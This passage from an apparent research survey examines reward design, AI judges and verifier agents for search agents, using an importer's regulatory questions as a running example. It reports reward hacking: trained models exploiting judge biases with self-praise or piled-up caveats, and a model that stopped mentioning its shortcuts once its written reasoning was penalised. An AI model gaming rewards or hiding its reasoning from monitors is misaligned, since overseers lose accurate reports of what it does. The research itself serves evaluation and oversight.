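Rewards for single steps are meant to credit the particular actions that deserve it. Xiong and colleagues let untrained agents attempt 1,000 questions and kept the runs that ended in the right answer. At each step in these runs, they sampled several possible next actions and had GPT-4o rank them. The ranking put answering above searching again if the evidence already sufficed, precise queries above vague ones, and queries likely to bring new information above repeated ones. The researchers then used the rankings to train both the agent and a critic, a separate model that picks the best of several proposed actions while the agent works.

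Agents' performance depended a good deal on where the step scores came from. One method continues a run many times from a given step and scores the step by how often the final answer is correct. On a set of multi-step questions, agents scored 49.6 with a critic trained this way, 55.6 with one trained only on final answers, and 57.9 with one trained on GPT-4o's rankings. These figures measure overlap with the correct answer on a scale that runs to 100. The first method did worst because, like the answer reward, it gives an irrelevant search a high score whenever the model already knows the answer.

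Sun, Wu and Mao (2026), in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, reward a search by how much its results help. They have the model draw the same intermediate conclusion several times with the retrieved passages and several times without them, and measure how predictable its words are in each case. A curve fitted beforehand on 50,000 search states converts predictability into an estimated chance of being right. The reward for the search is

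ΔR = estimated reliability with the passages − estimated reliability without them

A step without a search earns a reward if the model's estimated reliability was already above a fixed reference value. Across seven question sets, the agent was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the best competitor. It searched 6.8% less overall, about a fifth less on single-fact questions but slightly more on questions that needed several steps.

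This reward would discourage a search whose results change nothing. But it measures how certain the model is, not whether the passages are true. If the ministry's outdated page makes the model more certain of the old deadline, the search that found the page earns a positive reward. GPT-4o's rankings have a similar limit, because it can judge whether a query looks precise but did not check whether the page the query returned was current.

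### Why training feeds a judge's bias

When no key exists, a judge model's score becomes the reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split that score into three parts:

judge score = true quality + judge bias + noise

The bias is whatever the judge systematically rewards apart from quality, such as length or a confident tone. Suppose a judge grades the importer's reports from 0 to 1 and adds 0.1 whenever a report contains the sentence "all requirements checked against official sources". If eight attempts at a report differ in true quality by perhaps 0.03 and only one contains the sentence, that attempt will nearly always score highest, so the sentence becomes more common in the next round.

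Noise favours a different attempt each time, and its effects mostly cancel out over hundreds of steps. The bias and true quality each push in a consistent direction, but to raise true quality by 0.1 the agent may have to find and understand a foreign regulation, while adding the sentence takes six words. Early in training, quality is often easy to improve, and both parts rise. Later, the bias may be the easiest part left to increase.

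Reward hacking means raising a reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. Wang, Hao and colleagues define it more precisely as a period in which average bias rises while average true quality stays flat or falls.

Nobody can observe the two parts separately with ordinary judges, so the researchers added a known bias. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on two sets of tasks, instruction following and health questions. An ordinary judge model scored each answer, and a second check added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature, which was either particular words, a phrase of blessing, explicit self-praise or a fixed layout. In six of the eight combinations of task set and feature, the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between training steps 68 and 478. Exploitation tended to start sooner when the feature had already appeared often in good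 answers, presumably because training for quality also made the feature more common.

Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered the model's score on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions with physician-written rubrics, from 42.8 to 36.1, while training with the ordinary judge raised it to 47.4. On an instruction-following test, a version that had learned self-praise on the instruction tasks scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 after normal training. But on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a model compares answers, that version scored 10.5 and the normally trained one 8.5. The researchers suspect that the comparing model also favored what the training had taught. Real judges' biases are probably smaller than this bonus of 0.5 and more mixed, which would make them slower to exploit and harder to spot.

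Using a critic to choose among candidate actions can exploit the critic's bias even without further training. When Xiong and colleagues used their critic to pick the best of 15 candidate actions, accuracy on medical exam questions was 72.8%. With 20 candidates it fell to 71.2%, perhaps because a larger pool more often contains a bad action that the critic overrates.

Reward hacking also occurs in commercial training. According to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026), a Spanish news report, Anthropic noticed in February that its model Mythos Preview was adding more and more caveats because these raised its score on a reward for honesty. The company returned to a version from three days earlier and changed the training environment. In April it stopped changing its training environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of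 them. Human reviewers had dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms. A report with a caveat on every line would look scrupulous but would not help the importer decide which lines to check.

### A judge that errs and a rubric that omits

Suppose one criterion for the importer's report is "names the registration authority and gives the deadline". If the report gives only the deadline and the judge marks the criterion as met, the judge has made a mistake that a better judge would avoid. But if no criterion penalises false statements, the agent can add 50 doubtful claims in the hope of meeting more criteria, and even a perfect judge would reward it for doing so.

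Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two problems separately at the data company Scale AI. They trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models from different companies graded the same answers by the same rubrics, but its grades never entered the training. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the agent had newly won credit and calculated

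exploitation rate = newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / all newly credited criteria

The error rate is the share of the agent's apparent gains that the panel rejected, with each criterion counted by its weight. With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. These figures are cautious because a credit counted as wrong only if the whole panel rejected it.

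HealthBench scores, which were not used in training, followed the same pattern. Under the weak judge, the medical model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the stronger judge, it was still improving when training ended.

The judges mostly made ordinary mistakes. Of about 53,000 credits given wrongly, 36% went to answers that met only part of a criterion, and 35% to answers where the judge assumed something the text didn't state. In the rest, the judge accepted a related point in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

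The stronger judge did not fix the omissions. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they had the rubric, but preferred those of the model before training when they didn't. The gains were mainly in completeness, while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined. Because the two ways of using AI judges disagreed, the result doesn't settle which version was better. But the loss of factual correctness is a serious concern for users who cannot check the facts.

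Citation requirements can close some gaps in a rubric. Zhang, Lv and colleagues split each artificial question into about ten statements that a full solution must establish. A statement counts only if the answer names everyone and everything it refers to, the cited pages support it, and a chain of other supported statements connects it to the final answer. With R₀ as the answer reward (0 or 1) and C as the share of statements that count, scaled so that the best attempt in the group gets 1, the total is

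R = 0.7 × R₀ + 0.3 × R₀ × C

A wrong answer gets no reward, and a right answer without evidence gets a reward of 0.7. With the longer text limit, the larger model trained this way scored 24.8% on BrowseComp, compared with 18.9% for answer-only training, and cited more pages.

Without the connection requirement, the smaller model's BrowseComp score fell from 17.5% to 15.1%, because agents learned to find things that matched single statements but had nothing to do with the answer. When wrong answers could also earn the evidence reward, the score fell to 13.3%, below the 14.1% from before reinforcement learning. The researchers also counted no more than 20 citations per answer, since an agent might otherwise cite everything it could find. This method depends on questions that developers built from known clues, and nobody has a list of such clues for a question like what duties ten countries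 place on night lights.

### How an evaluator ages

Labels become outdated when the world changes, but an evaluator can become unreliable just because the agent changes. Developers usually test a judge on answers the model gives before training. GPT-4o-mini, for example, wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria in such answers. Training then steers the agent towards answers that the judge wrongly credits, so the early test did little to predict the exploitation rate of 65%. Zhang, Lv and colleagues report that their judge agreed with people on 95.1% of its decisions about support, but they checked ten runs from before reinforcement learning. The curve that Sun and colleagues fitted in advance has the same weakness, because it stays fixed while the model it describes changes.

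Some correct criteria also stop being useful. Once every attempt meets a criterion, it adds the same amount to every reward and no longer affects the advantages.

**Evolving rubrics.** Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, rewrite the rubric as the agent learns. For each training question, the procedure is:

1. Search the web with the original question and have a model write starting criteria from the results. These criteria stay in use throughout.
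2. Let the agent produce several answers. A model reads them all, with the agent's search results and the existing criteria, and writes new criteria. Some reward new facts or strengths. Others have negative weights and punish bad habits, such as copying pages word for word to score well on citations.
3. Have a judge model mark each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. The rubric score is the sum of weight × mark, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Smaller rewards for format, searching and citations are added to it, and GRPO updates the agent.
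4. Delete those of the new criteria on which all answers got the same mark. Of the rest, keep a fixed number, choosing those on which the marks vary most.

In a test on a single question, which asked for a survey paper, some answers contained Python code. The procedure produced a criterion against irrelevant code, and such answers became rarer. The new criteria were also more concrete, with about half requiring specific content, compared with 22% of the criteria that a model wrote without searching.

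The resulting agent, DR Tulu, gained between 4.4 and 14.5 points on four tests of long answers, compared with the same model before reinforcement learning. Because the comparison covers the whole training, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from changing the rubric along the way. A later conference version, *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research* (2026), reports that DR Tulu outperformed OpenAI's deep research by 0.7% on average, at about a thousandth of the cost per question.

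The fourth step is a weakness for the importer's problem. If every attempt gives the old registration deadline, a criterion about the deadline gets the same mark each time and drops out. If no attempt finds the packaging-waste register, the new criteria will probably omit it too, since the model that writes them works from the agent's searches. The starting criteria could help, but they come from a single search that may return the ministry's outdated page.

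**Training the evaluator with the agent.** Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OASES*, use one model as both searcher and evaluator. After each search, the model gets a second prompt asking it to answer the original question using only what it has found so far. The program scores that provisional answer against the key. If γₜ is the score after search t, and γ₀ the score before any search, then

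reward for search t = α × (γₜ − γₜ₋₁)

where α sets how much the step rewards count next to the reward for the final answer. If the provisional answers score 0, 0, 1 and 1, the second search earns α and the other two earn nothing. The step rewards always add up to α × (last score − γ₀), so an agent cannot collect more by adding pointless searches. If the model knew the answer from the start, its searches earn nothing, which avoids the flaw in the method that continues a run many times.

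The algorithm also rewards each provisional answer as a separate attempt, with its own γₜ, so the evaluator is trained on the kind of search history that the agent currently produces. Only the searcher runs after training, so the evaluator adds no computation when people use the agent. OASES beat strong competing training methods on five sets of multi-step questions.

However, OASES needs the correct answer at every step, and an outdated answer key does more harm here than with an answer reward. Suppose the model remembers the old deadline, so γ₀ is 1. If it then finds the new law and corrects its provisional answer, the score drops to 0, and the search that found the law earns a penalty of −α. The model also gives one provisional answer before any search, so training rewards correct recall there, which could strengthen the reliance on memory that the method is meant to reduce.

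**Rubric dropout.** Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, keep the rubric as it is but ignore a random part of it at each training step. If mₖ is 1 for the criteria in use and 0 for the others, wₖ the weight and sₖ the judge's verdict, then

R = Σ mₖwₖsₖ / Σ mₖwₖ

All attempts at a question are graded on the same selection of criteria, since otherwise the algorithm would compare answers graded on different ones. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a list, no longer earns a reward every time, because the selection doesn't always include that criterion.

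Rubrics often contain several criteria for the same requirement, which weakens the method. If three such criteria each have a 50% chance of being dropped independently, all three disappear only one time in eight. The researchers also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, so that the requirement disappears half the time. This improved results a little further.

The researchers trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, grade the models on different questions. When no grading criteria were dropped during training, the score from GPT-4o-mini for medical answers climbed to 72%, while the score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. With half the criteria dropped, the average score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 over the last 200 steps rose from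 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on scientific ones.

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On the scientific questions, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Dropout raised the peaks only slightly, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment would have got most of the benefit without it. But finding that moment requires a second, better judge, because the score on the training criteria was still high over the last 200 steps, at about 98% on medical questions and 95% to 96% on scientific ones, with or without dropout.

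### Gains without a true score

The gains from OASES and the step rewards were measured against answer keys, while those from evolving rubrics and dropout were mostly measured by other judge models. Yang and colleagues argue that a stronger judge is enough to detect reward hacking. If its bias were fixed, it would be wrong by the same amount throughout, so its score could not fall because of that bias while the training judge's score rises. This is a good argument when the two scores diverge, but as they acknowledge, it doesn't rule out a stronger judge whose errors change as the agent changes.

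It also gives no reassurance when both scores rise, because they would rise together if the agent learned to write false statements that both judges find convincing. Judges may well share such weaknesses, since the weak and strong judges in the Scale AI experiment made the same kinds of mistakes. The panel there agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, but those graders were experts judging medical answers, a subject they know well. On product rules for night lights in a small country, three leading models might all have learned the old deadline. A grader that runs its own searches, like the verifier agents in the next section, would have a chance of finding the new one.

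Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. As training succeeds, the two likelihoods converge. In all four main runs, this measure closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. The measure is probably most useful for deciding when to stop training. It cannot detect requirements missing from the rubric, and the evidence that it works comes from its agreement with the same panel.

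### Penalising the written reasoning

Penalising what an agent writes in its reasoning can make it less likely to mention the shortcuts it takes. Answers can be right for bad reasons, so a judge could also assess the reasoning that most current agents write before they act, and penalise plans to skip a check. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

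Google monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In a safety report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, so that the reasoning stays useful for monitoring. Mowshowitz thinks such precautions have mostly worked so far, but that other factors are making reasoning harder to monitor.

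This risk comes from rewarding what a model writes about its process. Queries and opened pages are different because a log records them whatever the agent writes, so a developer can reward an agent for opening the regulation without teaching it to hide anything. But the agent may then learn to open the regulation just for the reward and answer from memory, and its log would look the same as if it had used what it read.

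## Checking one search agent with another

A verifier agent is a judge model that runs its own searches to check a claim, so it can find a law that is newer than its training data. The importer could give a report to such an agent, and a developer could use one in place of a fixed answer key. The verifier is useful only if it catches the first agent's mistakes.

### A checker with the same tools

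In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a checker needs the abilities of the agent it checks, above all the ability to search. They call this principle "capability parity". They examined five existing tests of research reports and found that the graders mostly assessed the writing, the coverage and whether claims matched the cited pages. These checks don't reveal when a well-cited fact is out of date.

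A system built at Amazon Web Services checks reports by first having an agent research the user's question on its own. The agent uses what it finds to write yes-or-no questions that a good report should satisfy, and a language model then checks the report against them. Human raters found the questions easier to verify when the agent could search (0.91 on a scale up to 1) than when it worked from memory (0.75).

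DREAM also checks whether a report's 30 most important claims are true. To check a claim that inflation has dropped to 2%, for example, it searches for the current inflation rate, because a query containing the claim would mostly bring up pages that agree with it. It collects supporting and contradicting passages separately, and a judge model then weighs them.

To test the checklists, the researchers chose 20 questions on fast-moving subjects and had an agent write three reports on each. The first used the web as of December 2025, the second only pages from before January 2025, and the third only pages from before January 2024. The average checklist score fell from 79 to 45 to 22. Under the rubrics of an older test, DeepResearch Bench, the first two sets of reports both averaged 50 for comprehensiveness and the third averaged 45. On a question about the current pope, the third report scored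 highest under those rubrics, although it presumably named a pope who had since died.

The older rubrics fail because, like the checklists of *LiveResearchBench*, they check which topics a report covers. For a question on TikTok's legal status in the United States, one criterion checked whether the report gave the deadline for selling the business, while DREAM's checklist checked whether it gave 23 January 2026. But the agent that wrote DREAM's checklists searched the same web in the same month as the agent that wrote the current reports. The test therefore shows that DREAM detects reports that are out of date compared with the web, but not what happens when the web itself is out of date on the law, as with the ministry's old deadline.

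For the test of false claims, the researchers wrote 15 pairs of a true and a false claim and found a real page supporting each claim, including the false ones. As they replaced more of the true claims with false ones, DeepResearch Bench's citation score stayed near 100%, while DREAM's score for factual accuracy fell almost in proportion to the share of false claims. DREAM's result is weaker evidence for the value of searching than it looks, because many of the false claims are well known, such as that the Earth is flat or that people use only 10% of their brains, and a model can reject them from memory.

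The score itself also needs care:

factual accuracy = (supported + ½ × partly supported) / (supported + partly supported + contradicted)

The score excludes claims that DREAM cannot settle. If DREAM confirmed 12 of the importer's 30 main claims, contradicted 3 and found nothing useful on the other 15, the score would be 12/15, or 80%, even though half the claims remained unsettled. This could easily happen with product rules in small countries.

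### Specialists who missed planted errors

A verifier agent only needs to compare well with the alternative, usually a specialist, to be worth using. Specialists are less reliable at this work than one might expect.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD students who had published as first authors in fields such as public health, education and control theory. The students wrote research questions from their own specialties, had three search agents answer them, and chose the one report from each agent that they felt most confident checking. They then judged 40 claims per report on their own.

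A quarter of the claims were planted tests whose correct verdict the researchers already knew. The researchers made most of these by taking a real sentence from a report and inserting an error, such as reversing cause and effect or leaving out a qualification. The rest were narrow claims that their cited source plainly supported. The students knew there were hidden tests and had to pass them to get full pay.

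The checkers judged 87 of the 143 planted claims correctly (60.8%). Because 120 of the claims were false, rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. The checkers must have accepted between 33 and 56 false claims in their own fields.

The researchers' pilot work suggests why. Settling one claim can take hours because the evidence may be scattered over several papers, and readers' attention fades over a long report. People who studied one branch of language model research were also slower and less accurate on a neighbouring branch. Adding a second reader helped little, because readers from a slightly different field tended to defer to the first.

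### Audit-then-Score

Huang and colleagues therefore treat the specialists' labels as a first draft of the answer key. Their procedure, Audit-then-Score, works as follows:

1. Specialists label every claim, which produces version 0 of the key.
2. A verifier agent, called the challenger, checks the same claims. Where it disagrees with the key, it submits its own verdict with its evidence.
3. An auditor compares the two justifications and accepts the challenger's only if its evidence is better. In the main experiment, the auditors were the same PhD students.
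4. The accepted changes go into the next version of the key.
5. Only then do the researchers score the challenger, using the new version.

They ran three audit rounds, each with a stronger challenger. SmolAgents is an existing open-source agent, and DeepFact-Eval is the team's own.

| Round | Challenger | Claims needing expert work | Share of all expert time | Planted claims right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
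| 0 | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | about 86% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The three audits took about half as much time as the first labelling, but the whole project used more than 400 expert hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim. Maintainers could save a little time by auditing only some of the disputes. Auditing a random three quarters of them would have brought the key to 89.5%, while auditing a quarter would have left it at 76.2%.

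The researchers also tracked who corrected whom. The shares below match the totals for the first audit.

| Specialist alone | Agent | Specialist after the audit | Share of planted claims | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% | The agent corrected the specialist |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% | The specialist rejected a good correction |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% | The specialist resisted a bad argument |
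| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% | The agent misled the specialist |
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% | Both were right throughout |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0% | |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0% | |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | Nobody found the error |

The specialists alone were right on about 61% of these claims and the agent on about 73%. Together they were right on about 80%. The gain comes from claims that only one of them got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had found no published test in which people with an oversight method beat a leading model on its own. This result comes close to being one, though GPT-4.1 was not the strongest model available.

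The PhD students also resisted the agent surprisingly well. When it was wrong and they had been right, they kept their verdict in about five cases out of six. In the Google DeepMind study, people who saw an AI's verdict and reasoning gave way far more often, and people did best when they saw only the evidence. The students knew the subject, had already committed to an answer and knew that the agent made mistakes. The importer might meet the last of these conditions, but not the other two.

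When the specialist and the agent were both wrong (the bottom row of the table), the error was never corrected. In most of these cases they probably gave the same verdict, so there was no dispute to settle.

### The verifier that came out of it

DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report for context, writes several queries, summarises the pages it finds and then checks each page for the details the claim depends on. If the evidence is insufficient, it searches again. It judged 83.4% of the 621 test claims correctly with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. In the conference version, Huang and colleagues report that with GPT-4.1 it beat the best earlier research agent by 14.3 points and the best traditional fact-checker by 24.9.

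Those older checkers either rejected too many good claims or approved too many bad ones. The traditional ones rely on short search snippets and tend to reject claims the snippets don't cover. SAFE, for example, recognised only 41% of the good claims. The research agent GPT-Researcher recognised 99% of the good claims but also approved roughly seven in ten bad ones. About 59% of the test claims were good, according to the published shares, so approving every claim would have done as well as the best traditional checker.

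DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 approved 88% of the good claims and, by the same arithmetic, somewhat more than a fifth of the bad ones. If it did equally well on the importer's report, with its 90 correct claims and 10 wrong ones, it would flag about 19 claims, 8 of which would be wrong, and miss 2 errors. Paying a lawyer to check 19 claims instead of 100 would save a lot of money. The automated check costs $1.16 per claim, or $116 for the report. Checking claims in groups of ten cuts this to $21 but lowers accuracy to 76.3%.

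### How far to trust the 90.9%

All of the figures for the key's accuracy come from planted claims, most of which are errors that the researchers inserted. An inserted error contradicts a published source. A search agent's own errors include claims that rest on an outdated or one-sided source, which are much harder to expose. The planted true claims were also easy by design, since the researchers chose narrow statements with a clear citation. So 90.9% is a fair estimate of the audited key's accuracy on clear-cut cases, but nobody knows how accurate it is on the other 478 test claims.

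The specialists did not simply learn to reject claims, since 73% of the claims without inserted errors count as supported in the final key. This was a concern because so many planted claims were false that auditors who merely became more suspicious from round to round would also have scored better.

The audits also depend on what the challengers find. Huang and colleagues replaced the specialists with agents, each of which judged between its own earlier verdict and another agent's. A weak agent auditing a strong one did about as well as the reverse, and every pairing did better than the audited agent alone. They conclude that the evidence already found limits the result more than the auditor's skill does. A better auditor doesn't help if the specialist and the challenger have both relied on the ministry's old page.

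A more serious problem for the comparison between verifiers is that the challenger in rounds 2 and 3 was DeepFact-Eval itself. Its objections led to changes in the answer key on which it later scored highest, while GPT-Researcher and the traditional fact-checkers had no chance to object. Specialists approved every change, so the key does not simply repeat DeepFact-Eval's opinions. But any correct objection that only GPT-Researcher would have raised is missing from the key, so it still counts against GPT-Researcher. The 14-point lead is probably too large to come from this alone.

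Tests on older sets of claims avoid that problem, but their labels may be wrong. On 188 scientific claims from the SciFact dataset, DeepFact-Eval agreed with the labels 84.6% of the time. The researchers re-examined the 29 disagreements, many of which seemed to be labeling errors, and raised their estimate of its accuracy to 94.7%. They did not re-examine the other 159 claims, where verifier and label might both be wrong, so the audit could hardly have lowered the verifier's score.

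The researchers know that the key may gradually take on the habits of its challengers and auditors, and they propose safeguards:

- A new audit starts only when a challenger does better than the current key on the planted claims.
- Specialists check the key again once changes by agents affect more than 5% of its verdicts.
- Every version has a number and a list of changes, and every published score names its version.

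These safeguards would catch an answer key that was accumulating clear-cut errors, and they let outsiders see who changed what. They are weaker against a slow drift in judgement calls, where the only check is the specialists' own opinion. A stricter rule that required both a human and an agent to approve each change helped slightly in round 2 and hurt slightly in round 3. Inviting challenges from several unrelated verifiers before scoring any of them would probably do more good.

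### Judge agents against a human grader

Checking is much easier if somebody first breaks the task into small questions. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) does this for 130 search tasks, such as finding five pieces of furniture that together fit a budget. For each task, the researchers wrote a judge agent, a program that works through a tree of requirements. The trees have 50 nodes on average and up to 603. Each branch ends in yes-or-no questions, such as whether the linked page gives the price in the answer. Failing an essential requirement gives the whole branch a score of zero, while meeting other requirements earns partial credit.

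To test the judge agents, one person who had not helped build them graded 30 answers to 15 tasks by hand. The person and the judge agents disagreed on 35 of the 720 yes-or-no checks. The grader and an experienced developer of the judge agents then reviewed these disagreements together and attributed 27 to the grader's own mistakes. Three were mistakes by the judge model, four occurred because the program could not read text in a collapsed section of a page, and one occurred because two sources gave different years. The researchers therefore report that 99% of the judge agents' verdicts were correct, while the person's error rate was nearly 4%.

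The test was small, the umpire was not neutral, and here too nobody rechecked the 685 checks on which both sides agreed. But the result is plausible, since the work is tedious and a program doesn't get tired. People spent more than 1,000 hours building the tasks and their judge agents, and the importer has no judge agent for a question asked twice a year. The judge agents also accept a statement if at least one cited source backs it, even when another contradicts it, so they would accept the old deadline.

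### The dispute over AI relevance judges

A similar question arises on a larger scale with answer keys for search engines, which record whether each of thousands of pages is relevant to a query. AI models would make these judgments far more cheaply than people, but researchers disagree about whether the models are good enough.

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) reviews the evidence for and against using AI to judge search results. Microsoft has used AI judges for its search engine Bing since late 2022, alongside human experts. Its researchers found that AI labels matched searchers' own feedback much more closely than hired human judges' labels did. At the 2024 round of TREC, a long-running competition for search systems, AI labels and human labels produced similar rankings of the competing systems.

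AI and human judges can easily rank systems in a similar order when some systems are much better than others. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which agreement between AI and human rankings fell to a Kendall's tau of about 0.51 among the 20 best systems, so the two rankings ordered roughly a quarter of the pairs differently. When two critics of the TREC method entered a system designed to score well with the AI judge, it ranked fifth by the AI's labels and 28th by human labels.

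Balog and colleagues at Google DeepMind then ran their own test. They reordered the top 100 BM25 results, either with AI rankers or by the human relevance labels, sorted perfectly or with a few deliberate errors. On the 2019 queries, the perfect order had an nDCG@10 of 0.892 when scored with human labels, and the best AI ranker had 0.747. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge, the perfect order got 0.864 and that AI ranker got 0.947. The other AI rankers also scored higher than the perfect order with Gemini as judge.

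Some of the reversal might come from mistakes in the human labels that the AI judge spotted, since the perfect order is perfect only by those labels. But relevance depends on what a person wanted to know, so people have a better claim to define it than to define a fact. The experiment at least shows that AI rankers and AI judges apply a similar standard of relevance, which differs from that of human assessors. A new kind of search system that served people better could therefore lose under such a judge. The experiment did not show the bias toward AI-written text that many expect, as pages that an AI had rewritten scored about the same as the originals.

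Saha and colleagues asked whether AI judges are right for the right reasons. They had language models highlight the relevant passages in Wikipedia articles, then compared the results with passages highlighted by human assessors. In the 2009 set, GPT-4.1-mini highlighted about 72% of the text that people had, and about 62% of what it highlighted matched theirs. It did worse when the relevant text lay in several separate places or was a small part of a long article, as an exception deep inside a regulation would be. The models tested were small and cheap, so the exact figures will not hold for the strongest current ones.

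Both groups recommend using AI judges to save human effort while keeping people in charge of the labels. The favourable studies are probably the better guide for a developer weeding out bad versions of a system, but someone choosing between two leading agents, both built on language models like the judge's, should pay more attention to the critics.

### Models that make the same mistakes

AI judges may favour AI rankers because their errors overlap, and several studies have measured this overlap between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a four-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average across 71 models, compared with a third of the time for blind guessing. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% for guessing.

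Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and also finds that judge models give higher scores to models that resemble them.

Kim and colleagues show that when a judge model grades against its own answers, it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It therefore overrates weaker models, especially those related to it. It underrates stronger models because it marks their correct answers wrong when its own are mistaken.

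Measurements from 2026 also show models making the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The law of a single country is close to what the importer asks about. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four GPT and Claude models all failed the same six of 46 hard science questions and were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared. That sample is too small to determine how much the overlap exceeds chance.

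Percentages like these count only the cases where both models fail. A user who wants to know how often a second model would expose the first one's mistakes needs a broader count. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses one:

shared-error rate = answers both get wrong in the same way / answers at least one gets wrong

Suppose the importer's agent and a verifier are each wrong about 10 of 100 claims, are both wrong about 6, and give the same wrong answer on 5. The share of joint failures with the same answer is 5/6, or 83%. At least one of them is wrong about 14 claims, so the shared-error rate is 5/14, or 36%. Comparing their answers would expose half of the agent's ten errors. That is useful, but the verifier is a much less independent check than the two brand names suggest.

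None of these studies tested search agents. Search may help, since a page can correct an error that both models would make from memory, but two agents using the same search engine will also both miss the pages it fails to return.

### Who checks the checker?

A verifier that checks a search agent needs checking too. DeepFact checked the verifier against an answer key, relied on specialists to confirm the key, and used planted claims to measure the specialists' accuracy. Such a series of checks is useful only if it ends in a fact that does not depend on another judge of the same kind.

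In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) describe how such a chain can fail without anyone cheating. They write about AI agents that would research the safety of their own successors, but most of their argument applies to any work that people are bad at judging. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Agents also make mistakes that no human would make, so reviewers don't know to look for them. And ten studies that all rest on one unstated assumption look like ten independent pieces of evidence, as would ten claims about a country's rules that all assume the importer's night light is not a toy.

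Adding another agent is therefore the weakest option. Each extra checker catches some errors that the earlier ones missed, so the remaining errors are increasingly ones that all the agents make.

Splitting the work into smaller questions does better, but only where those questions are easy to answer. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some will still require judgements on which experts disagree, and that existing methods don't show how to combine answers whose errors are correlated. In *Mind2Web 2*, a careful reader could settle nearly every question by opening a page, for example to check whether a link gives the deadline. Opening a page would not settle whether a lamp is legally a toy, however finely the rest of the work is divided.

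A verifier that uses different sources from the agent, such as a legal database, is less likely to share its errors. The verifier should have at least the same tools as the agent, as it does under the DREAM principle.

Planted errors end the chain of checks, at least for the kinds of errors they represent, because whoever inserts an error knows it is there without having to judge the rest of the report. The importer could change ten details in a report, such as a deadline or a required document, and count how many changes the verifier flags. This takes an hour and doesn't require a lawyer. A verifier that misses four of the ten is not worth relying on. Even finding all ten would only show that it notices claims that published sources contradict. A recent rule change that caught the firm unprepared is a harder and better test, because old pages still support the wrong answer.

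The importer can also stop adding checkers when the answer comes from outside the web, such as an email from the registration office that enforces the deadline or a laboratory test of the plug. These answers are slow, so they suit the few claims on which a shipment depends. They can still be useful later, because the importer can plant the claims they settle in next year's report to test the checking agent.

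## What sampling, agreement and confidence scores can prove

Planted errors measure how good a checker is. To measure the agent itself, a competent person can check a random sample of its claims and count the errors.

### A random audit

Suppose the company behind the importer's agent draws 60 claims at random from last month's reports, and a lawyer finds all of them correct. The error rate p could still be above zero. If it were 2%, a sample of 60 would be clean about 30% of the time, since the chance of that is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Auditors usually quote the error rate at which a clean sample would happen only one time in 20:

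(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

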